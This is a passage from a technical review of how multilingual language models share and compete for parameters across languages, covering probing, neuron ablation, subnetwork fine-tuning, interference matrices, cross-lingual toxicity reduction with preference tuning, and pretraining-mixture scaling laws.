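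Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared grammar in two eight-billion-parameter models. Llama-3-8B's training text is over 90% English, while Aya-23-8B was built for 23 languages. For each grammatical concept in each language, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from the vectors in the middle layer. Then they found the 32 features with the largest effect on each probe.

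Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was in the top set of all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues deleted every feature that was in the top set of at least two languages, the accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, so a balanced mixture of languages in pretraining does not seem necessary for shared grammar.

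Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the influence of the language mixture directly. They pretrained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another model without English. In all the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers responded most evenly to the different languages. In the model without English, this evenness peaked in layers 5 and 6, close to where mBERT's alignment peaked. A four-layer model did not show the pattern.

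These shared features take time to form. *Copy First, Translate Later* tracks a 1.7-billion-parameter model through pretraining on nine languages. The model first learned to copy word pieces, which works for words that two languages share, such as "incorrectamente" in Spanish and Portuguese. It began to translate words with no pieces in common only after about 11 billion word pieces of training.

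Harrasse and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on Arabic, Chinese or German text and compared its features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features are mostly specific to one language, and the changed features raised the probability of words in the fine-tuning language. Fine-tuning also had some effect on features of other languages. After fine-tuning on German, for example, more Arabic features were among those that had changed strongly. Hoang and colleagues found that gradient conflicts cluster in the early and late layers, which is consistent with these layers having the fewest shared features.

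### Neurons and attention heads that several languages need

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, switched off neurons in 20 open models. They defined a neuron as one row or column of a parameter matrix, and counted it as belonging to a language if setting it to zero changed the model's output vector by more than a threshold on text in that language. They called neurons that belonged to all six test languages "shared" and the rest of each language's neurons "exclusive". The name "exclusive" is misleading, because it also covers neurons that belong to five of the six languages.

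Shared neurons and exclusive neurons each made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Switching off either group made the models far worse at predicting text, while switching off an equal number of random neurons hardly changed their predictions. In early models such as LLaMA-1 and Qwen1.5, a shared neuron mattered about as much as an exclusive one. In Qwen2.5, a shared neuron mattered far more, often by several orders of magnitude.

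Newer models in a series had more shared neurons relative to exclusive ones. Within a series, this ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with multilingual test scores. However, a series such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B has only three models, and two measures that both rise over time will almost always correlate strongly across three points. The newer models also had more and better training data, which could have raised both the ratio and the scores.

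*Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds neurons specific to one language mainly in the later layers of Llama-3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya-Expanse, whereas studies of older models had found them near both the input and the output. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that these neurons move a text's vector between a space of meanings shared by all languages and a space specific to one language.

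In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found similar sharing among attention heads. They estimated how much each head of Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B contributed to a correct translation in all 56 directions between eight languages. The most widely used heads ranked among the top 20 in every direction. For each target language, they then replaced the outputs of the ten most helpful heads with average values. Translation scores fell about twice as much as when they did the same to random heads in the same layers. The models also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on general-knowledge questions in a single language, so these heads do more than translate. The effect on grammar judgements was smaller.

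If translation uses parameters that languages share, training a model on more Xhosa text should improve its translation from Xhosa, even if the text includes no translations. Brinton and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 million word pieces, either of unaligned text that was 80% Xhosa or of Xhosa–English sentence pairs. Its Xhosa-to-English score rose from 16.8 to 24.8 with the unaligned text and to 24.9 with the pairs. For TinyAya-3B, the gain from unaligned text was 73% of the gain from pairs.

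Fine-tuning on the sentence pairs also lowered Llama's French-to-English score from 43.3 to 38.9, compared with 42.3 after fine-tuning on the unaligned text. The larger drop may be negative interference from the pairs, or it may come from the lack of French in them, since 20% of the unaligned text was English, French and German. Adding the same 20% to the sentence pairs would show whether the pairs themselves caused the drop.

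### Finding a subnetwork for each language

In their follow-up study of XLM-R, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette connected the parts of the model that languages share to the training data. They kept the tasks, training data and TracIn method of the original tracing study, but used the larger sample of test items. For each language they looked for a subnetwork, the attention heads that remain after pruning those the language does not need. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov had earlier pruned models language by language in a similar way.

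Imagine a switch ξ on every head, where 1 leaves the head's output as it is and 0 removes it. The importance of head i in layer j for a language is

HI(i, j) = average over texts x in that language of |∂L(x) / ∂ξ(i, j)|

The derivative is the slope of the loss as the switch moves, so a head is important if turning it down would quickly change the loss. The absolute value keeps opposite effects from cancelling, so a head with a slope of +0.2 on one text and −0.2 on another has an importance of 0.2 instead of zero.

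Choenni and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned for the task in one language, removed the 10% of attention heads with the lowest importance scores, and repeated this until the model was down to 95% of its original performance. Like the rule for gradient steps, the importance score is a first-order estimate. It estimates the effect of slightly weakening a head, whereas pruning removes the head entirely. Two heads with the same function can each score as unimportant, because the model can still rely on the other.

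XLM-R's smaller version has 144 attention heads, and the procedure removed between 42 and 84 of them, depending on the task and language. In XNLI, all 74 heads in the German subnetwork were also among the 102 in the English one. On every task, some heads were in no language's subnetwork, so the model had spare capacity. The heads that all five languages used were mostly in the lower layers for PAWS-X and mostly in the higher layers for XNLI. Choenni and colleagues relate this to evidence that models process grammar in lower layers and meaning in higher ones.

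The subnetworks include only attention heads. All the languages share the feed-forward networks and the table of word-piece vectors, which alone holds about 70% of the model's parameters. Even two languages with no heads in common would therefore share most of the model.

Choenni and colleagues first applied the subnetworks only at test time, to a model fine-tuned normally on all five languages. For almost every language, using its own subnetwork made the model rely more on that language's training data, by one to eight percentage points. They take this as evidence that some separation between languages arises without special training.

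The increase with a language's own subnetwork is small, and sometimes a related language's share rose more. For German reviews, German's share of the 100 most influential examples rose from 33% to 35%, while English's share rose from 17% to 24%. As a control, Choenni and colleagues tested three random subnetworks on German paraphrase pairs, and none increased German's share. They chose German because it had the smallest increase with the real subnetwork, two points, which would be the easiest to match by chance. The two tracing studies differed by more than two points for some languages, so a rise of that size is weak evidence by itself.

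### Training each language in its own subnetwork

In sparse fine-tuning, each language uses and updates only its own subnetwork. Choenni and colleagues trained the model on batches in one language at a time, with the heads outside that language's subnetwork switched off. In earlier work on dependency parsing, they had found fewer gradient conflicts with this kind of training.

On PAWS-X, sparse fine-tuning raised average test accuracy from 74.8% to 78.4%. The 74.8% baseline is the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with all its heads and then cut down to each language's subnetwork for the test, not the accuracy of the full model.

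| PAWS-X test language | Full fine-tuning, then cut down (%) | Sparse fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| English | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| Spanish | 78.2 | 80.5 |
| French | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Korean | 67.1 | 69.9 |
| Average | 74.8 | 78.4 |

The complete model reached 83% on the PAWS-X development set and 90% on MARC. On MARC, the subnetworks averaged about 74.5% after full fine-tuning and 75.7% after sparse fine-tuning. The test and development sets differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 15 points. The comparison therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that a model with missing heads works better if the same heads were missing during training. It does not show that sparse fine-tuning beats ordinary fine-tuning. On PAWS-X, German accounts for 10.8 of the 18 points the five languages gained in total, and French lost 2.3.

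Choenni and colleagues conclude that the gains from sparse fine-tuning come at least partly from better sharing between subnetworks. If sparse fine-tuning worked by keeping languages apart, in-language reliance should have risen. It often fell compared with the complete model, for Korean on PAWS-X and for Chinese, French and Spanish on MARC. The largest rise on PAWS-X, six points, was in French, the only language that lost accuracy.

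Choenni and colleagues repeated the training with random subnetworks of the same size. These relied on their own language far more than the original ones did. For English, 97% of the most influential examples were English. But average accuracy was only about 56%, roughly the score for always answering "not a paraphrase", so the models had apparently learned almost nothing about the task. Choenni and colleagues suggest that a random subnetwork must learn the language as well as the task, and turns to other languages only once it has exhausted the data in its own. The result shows that extreme reliance on one language does not indicate a good model, but it is not evidence of how a working model uses its data, because these models performed at chance.

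Across languages and training checkpoints, accuracy on both PAWS-X and MARC tended to be lower when the model relied more on training data in the test language. This fits the idea that sharing helps, but accuracy also rises from epoch to epoch while in-language reliance falls in later epochs, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing languages at the same checkpoint would avoid this problem, but Korean alone could still create the correlation, since it combines low accuracy with high reliance on its own data.

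Language pairs whose subnetworks shared more heads also had more positive influence on each other's predictions, while negative influence was not strongly related to this overlap. Choenni and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that models could share more without increasing interference. The evidence is limited, though, because five languages make only ten pairs, and on PAWS-X four of those include Korean, which is an outlier on almost every measure.

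Restricting two languages to the attention heads that both their subnetworks contained did not reliably increase sharing. Sharing grew for Spanish and French on PAWS-X and for German and English on MARC, two pairs that had already shared more after sparse fine-tuning. There was no clear benefit for pairs that had not.

### English training that reduces toxic text in 17 languages

Preference tuning trains a generative model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation, and then tested the models in 17 languages.

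The test prompts are about 1,000 texts, either translated or written for the purpose, that tend to elicit toxic continuations. The models wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, and the Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored them. The main measure is the probability that at least one of the 25 is toxic. Each model is compared with itself before DPO, so the drop in this probability shows the effect of the training.

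| Model | Parameters (billions) | Toxic before DPO (%) | Toxic after DPO (%) | Perplexity before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 | 46.8 | 3.9 | 18.7 / 23.7 |
| BLOOM | 1.7 | 45.6 | 6.3 | 18.6 / 25.4 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 | 49.2 | 14.5 | 19.1 / 21.6 |
| Llama2 | 7 | 55.5 | 21.4 | 14.3 / 17.0 |
| Llama3 | 8 | 64.2 | 20.1 | 16.3 / 19.9 |
| Aya-23 | 8 | 56.8 | 23.2 | 15.8 / 18.3 |

Preference tuning on English data alone reduced mGPT's average probability of generating toxic text across 17 languages from 46.8% to 3.9%. The drop was smaller in larger models. Li and colleagues think this is because they trained those models through small added matrices with less than 2% of the parameters, but updated every parameter of the two smallest models. Training raised perplexity, which indicates somewhat less fluent text, and the larger models also produced less varied text. The larger BLOOM model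 did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests in four languages.

Li and colleagues explain the transfer through the feed-forward part of each layer, which adds up the contributions of many neurons:

output = Σ σ(k_j · x) v_j

x is the vector of the current word piece, and σ is a function that lets positive numbers through and mostly suppresses negative ones. Each neuron j has a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. If x points in a similar direction to k_j, their inner product is large and the neuron fires. The layer then adds v_j, scaled by the strength of the firing, to x. This makes certain next word pieces more likely, and multiplying v_j by the model's output matrix shows which ones.

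One study looked for toxic neurons in mGPT by training a probe to recognise toxic English comments and picking the 100 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to it. Of these neurons, 36 also fired as the model continued toxic English prompts. Many of their value vectors promoted words on a single theme in several languages. For example, one raised the probability of pieces of "propaganda", "corrupt" and "fraud", along with Russian and German word pieces.

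The same neurons also fired on toxic prompts in many of the other languages, so both the keys and the values work across languages, which Li and colleagues call dual multilinguality. After DPO on English, the neurons fired less in all 17 languages. On this account, English training benefits other languages because it makes the model activate a few shared neurons less.

To test causation, Li and colleagues changed the neurons' activations directly in the model without DPO. Lowering the activations of the 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in total, reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons with sexual themes made continuations of "I want to" obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. This is strong evidence that the neurons affect toxic text in many languages, especially since the researchers had chosen them using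 only English.

These results do not establish that DPO works mainly through the 36 neurons, because DPO changes many other parameters too. A direct check would be to restore those neurons to their pre-DPO activations in the model after DPO and measure how much of the toxicity returns in each language. If most of it returned in Korean as well as in English, the explanation would be close to proven.

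The drop in toxicity was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues reasoned that a shared neuron can fire on Korean text only if the Korean vector resembles its English counterpart. They measured this resemblance with sentence retrieval, which tests whether a sentence's English translation can be found among a set of candidates by comparing vectors. Using 200 toxic prompts per language, they found a correlation of 0.73 between retrieval accuracy in mGPT and the percentage drop in toxicity.

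Retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages in how much English safety training helps. Measuring it requires no fine-tuning, so a developer could use it to predict where that training will fall short. It is less clear that alignment between languages causes the difference. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, but they also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining, and less text could weaken both alignment and transfer. The study leaves out the languages where transfer is probably weakest, because the Perspective API covers only languages with a fair amount of data.

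### Which findings are about causes

A unit may respond to several languages without the model using it. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, a small set of features almost completely captures the difference between close languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, but no feature the researchers tried could make the model switch from one to the other. Brinkmann and colleagues similarly found that some features that strongly affected their probes had little effect on the text the model wrote.

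Switching units off gives better evidence if the effect is compared with that of switching off the same number of random units, since removing any large part of a network does damage. The effect exceeded this control for Chen and colleagues' neurons and Brinton and colleagues' attention heads. Turning a feature up is harder to interpret. When an effect appears only at several times the feature's natural strength, as with synonyms in Claude, the model is in a state it never reaches by itself. Brinkmann and colleagues found that such settings sometimes produced nonsense.

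These interventions test which units a trained model uses, but a unit may be essential in every language and still be a poor target for further training, because pretraining has already tuned it well. Chen and colleagues tested this by continuing to train three Llama models on 100,000 general documents per language, updating only shared neurons, only exclusive ones, or an equal number of random ones. On translated school mathematics problems, the three-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points from training shared neurons, 3.6 from exclusive ones and 0.7 from random ones. The eight-billion-parameter model gained 4.0 points from training exclusive neurons and lost 0.6 from training random ones.

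Chen and colleagues conclude that in more advanced models, the shared neurons have little left to learn. The choice of neurons clearly matters, but it is less certain whether shared or exclusive ones rank higher. All the scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions per language, so a gain of four points means ten more correct answers. On a broader knowledge test, most of the gains were half a point or less. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports that Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned only language-specific neurons, hoping to improve transfer, and the gains were inconsistent.

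## Pretraining with and without a second language

Most of what languages share inside a model develops during pretraining, so it is already present when fine-tuning begins, along with any loss in performance from training on the languages together. To measure that loss, researchers pretrain one model on a single language and another on the same language plus a second one, then test both in the same way. The three main comparisons of this kind found that adding a second language usually lowers performance. Their results differ on which second languages lower it least, partly because they count the text each model saw in different ways.

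### One language against two

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, pretrained eight-layer encoders on Wikipedia, some in a single language (Arabic, French, Russian, Hindi, Swahili or Telugu) and others in one of these plus English. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled data in its non-English language and tested it in that language.

The one-language models did better on all three tasks than the models also trained on English. They averaged 86.9 against 84.7 at finding names, 91.4 against 88.4 at part-of-speech tagging, and 62.0 against 58.6 at question answering. Swahili was the only language that gained from English. Telugu, with 300,000 sentences, lost the most at finding names (82.1 against 76.2), although earlier reports of negative interference had mostly concerned languages with plenty of text. In four languages out of six, the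 one-language models also beat XLM at finding names, a model roughly twenty times their size that covers 100 languages.

The comparison cannot show whether the English–Arabic model scored lower because English interfered or because the model trained less on Arabic, which is called dilution here. Every model trained for 500,000 steps, but the two-language models drew more often from larger corpora and so spent at least half of their steps on English. The English–Arabic model therefore saw at most half as much Arabic as the Arabic model did. Longer training fixes dilution, but interference needs a different remedy.

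Wang and colleagues also gave each language in a two-language model its own feed-forward layers and shared the rest. If dilution had caused the drop in performance, this should not have helped, because each language still got the same share of the training steps. Yet the separate layers recovered about four fifths of the lost performance on finding names and over two thirds on the other two tasks. Dilution was therefore probably the smaller part of the problem, although the separate layers also made the model larger, which could have made up for some of the drop.

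### Four suspected causes

Wang and colleagues looked into four possible causes of the interference.

**Corpus size.** They cut the French and Russian corpora to 100,000 sentences and repeated the comparison. This time the two-language models did better, for example scoring 83.2 against 81.7 at finding names in French. A model pretrained on so little text overfits, and adding a second language reduces the overfitting. The same thing happened with Swahili, where the one-language model's error on unseen text began to rise during pretraining. English scored about the same with either French corpus, 78.6 with the full one and 78.4 with the small one.

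English scored lower when paired with Russian (75.8) than with French (78.6), which suggests that distant languages interfere more, though this is a single comparison. Adding a related language did not recover the loss. When Marathi was added to English and Hindi, or Kannada to English and Telugu, scores within Hindi and Telugu changed by at most half a point, while zero-shot scores rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

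Wang and colleagues compared the gradients of two batches of text every ten steps. In the early epochs, the cosine similarity between English and Arabic gradients, and between English and French gradients, was negative, while the gradients of two English batches agreed. The English–English comparison is an important control because sampling noise alone can make gradients appear to conflict. Hoang and colleagues did not run one. These measurements do not prove that the early conflicts caused the lower scores at the end of training.

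**Parameters specific to one language.** For each language separately, a set of trained switches turned off the parameters that weren't needed for that language. The switches for two samples of English matched almost perfectly. Those for English and another language matched more closely in the lower layers than in the upper ones, and more closely in attention than in the feed-forward layers. Some groups of parameters that weren't needed for Arabic were useful for English.

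Wang and colleagues conclude that languages compete for a limited number of parameters. Their pruning result is also relevant to sparse fine-tuning, which separates languages only in the attention heads. If the same pattern holds in XLM-R, languages differ less in the attention heads than in the rest of the network.

### Separate layers and lost transfer

If languages compete for parameters, a natural remedy is to give each language its own. The table shows how this affected scores within a language and zero-shot transfer from English. An adapter is a small extra layer inserted after the attention and feed-forward parts of each transformer layer.

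| Model | Names: within / zero-shot | Tagging: within / zero-shot | Questions: within / zero-shot | XNLI: zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 86.9 / – | 91.4 / – | 62.0 / – | – |
| Two languages, all shared | 84.7 / 57.4 | 88.4 / 62.9 | 58.6 / 40.1 | 66.7 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | 86.5 / 13.8 | 90.5 / 5.8 | 60.9 / 1.7 | 41.1 |
| Separate attention layers | 84.8 / 16.7 | 89.6 / 6.0 | 59.4 / 1.6 | 41.8 |
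| Separate adapters | 85.0 / 57.0 | 89.6 / 62.8 | 59.6 / 39.9 | 66.6 |
| One shared adapter | 84.8 / 57.8 | 88.5 / 63.3 | 59.1 / 41.0 | 67.1 |
| Meta-learned adapters | 86.1 / 61.5 | 90.3 / 66.8 | 61.4 / 42.4 | 67.9 |

Separate feed-forward layers brought the within-language score for finding names almost back to the level of a one-language model, but zero-shot transfer fell from 57.4 to 13.8. This is probably because fine-tuning in English adjusts the English feed-forward layers and trains the classification head on their output. Arabic text then passes through different layers that fine-tuning did not change, and nothing in pretraining forced their output into the same form. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in each transformer layer, so the result is close to two separate models. Wang and colleagues describe this as a tension between reducing interference and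 improving transfer.

They eased it by changing how the adapters learn. In the ordinary version, Arabic's adapter trains on Arabic text alone, and the adapter can fit Arabic in ways that are no use to English. In the meta-learned version, each step on language i has two parts. The training procedure first tries out a step on the shared parameters θ using language i's gradient g_i, and checks how well every language j would do afterwards. It adjusts the adapter φ_i to improve that result:

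φ_i ← φ_i − α × gradient of [average over j of L_j(θ − βg_i, φ_j)]

It makes the actual update to the shared parameters only after that. α and β are learning rates. By the first-order rule, the trial step changes L_j by roughly −β(g_i · g_j). The adapter of language i affects the loss of a different language j only through this term, so it can lower that loss only by making the two gradients align better. In effect, the adapters learn to absorb whatever makes the languages pull the shared parameters in different directions.

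This method beat the fully shared model on average in every column. The single shared adapter fell well short of it, so extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. The method still scored 0.6 to 1.1 points below the one-language models. It also doubles the memory needed unless an approximation replaces the exact calculation. Swahili, the one language that English had helped, lost 0.8 points on XNLI.

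### An interference matrix for 83 languages

Six languages are too few to show which partners do harm. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained a small encoder for each of 83 languages and for every pair of them, which makes 3,403 two-language models. To afford this, they used just two layers, one million sentences per language and 10,000 training steps. They measured how well each model filled in hidden word pieces in new text, and scored the effect of language B on language A as

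I(A, B) = (L_A − L_A,B) / L_A

L_A is the loss in language A of a model trained only on A, and L_A,B is the loss in A of a model trained on both A and B. If adding B raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, the score is −0.10, meaning the loss is 10% worse.

All the scores were negative except one, for Bosnian, which gained slightly from Croatian. The effects were often asymmetrical. Welsh, for example, did little harm to its partners but was harmed a good deal by them. Languages with fewer resources tended to cause more harm and to be harmed more, although every language had the same number of sentences. Alastruey and colleagues think lower-quality text explains this.

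Languages that shared a script generally interfered less with each other, while languages from the same family showed no such pattern. The similarity of the vectors that two existing encoders gave to translated sentences did not predict interference either. However, the test of family is weaker than it looks, because many families in the sample are split between scripts. The four South Dravidian languages use four scripts, the three Semitic ones use three, and the Indo-Aryan ones use seven. Related languages written in different scripts share few word pieces, and a two-layer network has little capacity to learn their other similarities.

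The scores in the matrix probably reflect both interference and dilution. Alastruey and colleagues report that every run lasted 10,000 steps and do not mention a longer schedule for pairs. They do not state the batch size, but if it was the same for all models, each language in a pair got about half as much text as it did alone. A pair would then score zero only if a sentence in the partner language helped as much as a sentence in the language itself. Croatian might come close to that for Bosnian, but hardly any other pair could. Negative scores are therefore to be expected almost everywhere, even if the languages did not interfere at all.

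Dilution would also distort the comparison between languages. A language whose loss is still falling fast after 10,000 steps is hurt more when its text is halved, so it would look fragile with any partner. Comparing different partners of the same language is safer, because each partner replaces about the same amount of that language's text.

Alastruey and colleagues checked whether the scores carry over to 24-layer models trained on 20 million sentences per language. They paired Greek, Burmese and Dutch with partner languages listed as mild or harmful in the matrix, and tested the models on intent classification, which sorts short requests by what the user wants. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and each figure for one partner is an average over two different partners.

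| Language | Alone | One mild partner | One harmful partner | Four mild partners | Four harmful partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 45.78 | 42.69 | 40.20 | 36.44 | 36.17 |
| Burmese | 52.89 | 50.97 | 50.21 | 46.95 | 46.47 |
| Dutch | 44.56 | 43.50 | 41.55 | 37.07 | 36.64 |

The matrix predicted the right order in every case, which is impressive given that its scores came from two-layer models. With one partner, the choice of language made a difference of 0.8 to 2.5 points. With four, it made a difference of less than half a point, while adding any four languages lowered performance by 5.9 to 9.6 points. That large loss is consistent with each language getting a fifth of the text. Someone building a model for dozens of languages would gain little from choosing them by this matrix, and probably much more from training for longer.

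### The ATLAS transfer scores

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, built their measure so that dilution cancels out. They trained a model with two billion parameters on 42 billion word pieces of a target language. Then they trained a model of the same size on an equal mixture of the target and a source language, and recorded how many word pieces it needed to reach the same loss in the target. With d for the 42 billion and b for the mixed model's total, the transfer score is

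score = (2d − b) / d

Half of the mixed model's text is in the target language, so a score of zero (b = 2d) means that it needed the same amount of target-language text as the one-language model, and the source text neither helped nor hurt. A score of 1 (b = d) would mean that source text was as good as target text. If b is 2.4 times d, the score is −0.4, and the mixed model needed 20% more target-language text than the one-language model.

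The ATLAS matrix covers 38 languages and so has 1,444 entries, but Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 of them directly (an appendix counts 90, the number of ordered pairs among the ten languages they used). They estimated the others from an experiment that needed less compute. Starting from a model pretrained on over 400 languages, they continued training on one language at a time and measured how the loss changed in the rest. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the measured scores from these changes. In cross-validation, it explained 85% of the variation.

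The fit is good, but all ten languages have a fair amount of text. Estimates for poorly resourced languages such as Urdu and Pashto, which appear to interfere with every language they are paired with, depend on the same pattern holding for them. The estimates also suggest that the effect of later training in one language on another gives some indication of how well the two would have worked together in pretraining.

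English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages, ahead of French (16), Spanish (13) and Hebrew (11). The quality of English text may partly explain this. In the two-language experiments of *UberWeb* (2026), selecting better English text improved results in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. Better text in the other languages improved English results by 1.2%.

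English can also help languages that are not closely related to it. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, compared English and Russian as the main language in a mixture with Slavic languages and others written in Cyrillic. The two worked equally well until the main language made up more than half the text. Russian was slightly better beyond that point when the smaller languages had little text. A mixture of English and Russian was best.

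Scores in ATLAS also improved with model size. The gain was modest for language pairs that helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese. For pairs that interfered, such as English and Chinese, the score moved closer to zero in larger models. Training each model on more text had little effect on which pairs helped each other.

### Why the two matrices disagree

In both matrices, sharing a script helps. The average ATLAS score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones. If these scores are taken at face value, a language needs about 12% more of its own text when it trains with a same-script partner and about 20% more when the scripts differ. The matrices differ on the effect of language family, which also predicted transfer in ATLAS, and they seem to differ on whether transfer is symmetric.

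| | Interference matrix | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 layers | 2 billion parameters |
| Text in the one-language model | 1 million sentences | 42 billion word pieces |
| How the scores were obtained | Every pair trained | 80 or 90 measured, the rest estimated |
| A score of zero means | Equal loss after equal steps | Equal loss after equal text in the language |
| Same family | No clear effect | Better transfer |

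The two papers may disagree about language family partly because they define it differently. Alastruey and colleagues use narrow groups such as Germanic and Indo-Aryan, while Longpre and colleagues list English, Russian and Hindi all as Indo-European. If Longpre and colleagues also used these broad labels to analyse transfer, the two papers tested different things.

Model size probably also matters. Harrasse and colleagues found evenly shared features in 12-layer models but not in a four-layer one. A two-layer encoder may share little except word pieces, which depend on script. A model with two billion parameters could also share grammar, and related languages have more grammar in common.

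ATLAS and Alastruey and colleagues disagree less about symmetry than they seem to. A caption in ATLAS describes strong symmetry, but the correlation between the scores in the two directions is −0.11, so knowing that A helps B does little to predict whether B helps A. The symmetry exists only among pairs that share both family and script, such as French and Spanish. Alastruey and colleagues found asymmetry throughout, and some of it may come from dilution, which hurts languages unequally. Some asymmetry is surely real, since the first-order rule is symmetric only for a single step.

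Other contradictions are harder to explain. Hebrew is one of the most helpful partners in ATLAS, while the Semitic languages as a group were among the more harmful in the interference matrix. Hebrew was not among the ten languages that Longpre and colleagues trained in pairs, so its score is an estimate. Training a few Hebrew pairs directly would test the whole method with little compute.

### The curse of multilinguality

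Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, who built XLM-R, introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" for what happens when a model of fixed size is trained on more languages. Transfer improves results at first, especially for languages with little text, but then results decline for all languages. Dilution complicates this result too, because adding languages to a fixed training budget leaves less text for each.

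The cleanest recent test is in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz and colleagues, 2026). These models read text as images, so they need no vocabulary. Kesen and colleagues raised the number of languages from 4 to 8 and then 16, doubling the batch size each time so that every language kept the same amount of text. Results in the original four languages still fell on all five benchmarks, but a model 3.6 times as large more than made up the loss. Model capacity can therefore limit performance even when each language keeps the same amount of text, at least in a model with 86 million parameters.

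Kesen and colleagues also found that adding four languages in the Latin script hurt the original four as much as adding four languages in new scripts. This is weak evidence against script as a predictor, because only one of the original four, English, uses the Latin script. The others, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian, could not benefit from sharing a script with the added languages.

Foroutan and colleagues found hardly any curse of multilinguality in a model with three billion parameters. They kept English at 40 billion word pieces and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. English loss was 2.678 in both cases, and benchmark scores barely changed (50.1 and 49.6, with a margin of 1.9). When they gave rare languages a larger share of the non-English text, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute such harm to limited capacity and noisy text in rare languages, not to the number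 of languages itself. The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because the rarest languages contribute very little text in the natural mixture.

Longpre and colleagues put numbers on the cost. They fitted the loss in one language with the formula

L = L∞ + A·K^0.11 / N^α + B·K^−0.04 / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of size or text can remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that more languages need a larger model. The negative one, −0.04, means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, which is positive transfer.

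To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or about 32% less text per language. Training would take 3.84 times the original computation, the product of the two. Training a separate model for each group of languages would take four times the original, so sharing saves little computation. It saves much more storage, because the shared model would have 1.4 times the original number of parameters, while the separate models together would have four times.

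There seems to be no theoretical barrier to adding languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's vector space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. The paper still found a curse in practice, which depended on the data, the computing budget and the way of testing. The proof shows that good vectors exist, but not how to train a model that finds them.

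### Starting from a multilingual model or from scratch

Someone who needs a model in one language can either continue training a multilingual model or pretrain a new one in that language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared the two for eight languages, with two billion parameters in each model. The multilingual model had already seen a trillion word pieces in over 400 languages. It was ahead at first, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion word pieces, depending on the language. They offer no explanation. Continued training may not fully undo the compromises in the parameters that came from learning other languages, which would be Wang and colleagues' result on a much larger scale.

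Training from scratch does better only with far more data than any ordinary fine-tuning set contains. Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on 10,000 examples, or perhaps a million word pieces, which is about a hundred-thousandth of what training from scratch would need. With so little data, the benefit of multilingual pretraining outweighs the loss from interference between languages, even for a user who cares about only one of them.

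## Fine-tuning a classifier in one language and testing it in another

A developer who wants a Persian classifier but has no labelled Persian data must fine-tune a multilingual model on data from another language. To compare source languages, researchers fine-tune one classifier per language, test each in every language, and arrange the scores in a grid called a transfer matrix. These matrices show that English is often a poor source, and that a good source need not be related to the test language. They are much less useful for explaining why, because the datasets usually differ between languages, as do grammar and script.

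### How to read a transfer matrix

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) built such matrices for hate speech in 14 languages. This extract covers seven of the languages, for Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma-3-4B. Rows are test languages and columns are fine-tuning languages.

| Tested in ↓ / trained in → | Persian | Arabic | Indonesian | Urdu | Hindi | English | Korean |
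|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | **75** | 73 | 73 | 65 | 50 | 55 | 51 |
| Arabic | 67 | **90** | 49 | 67 | 51 | 55 | 53 |
| Indonesian | 60 | 79 | **75** | 65 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Urdu | 66 | 65 | 41 | **85** | 67 | 53 | 39 |
| Hindi | 65 | 51 | 53 | 82 | **75** | 60 | 43 |
| English | 47 | 53 | 49 | 49 | 47 | **94** | 51 |
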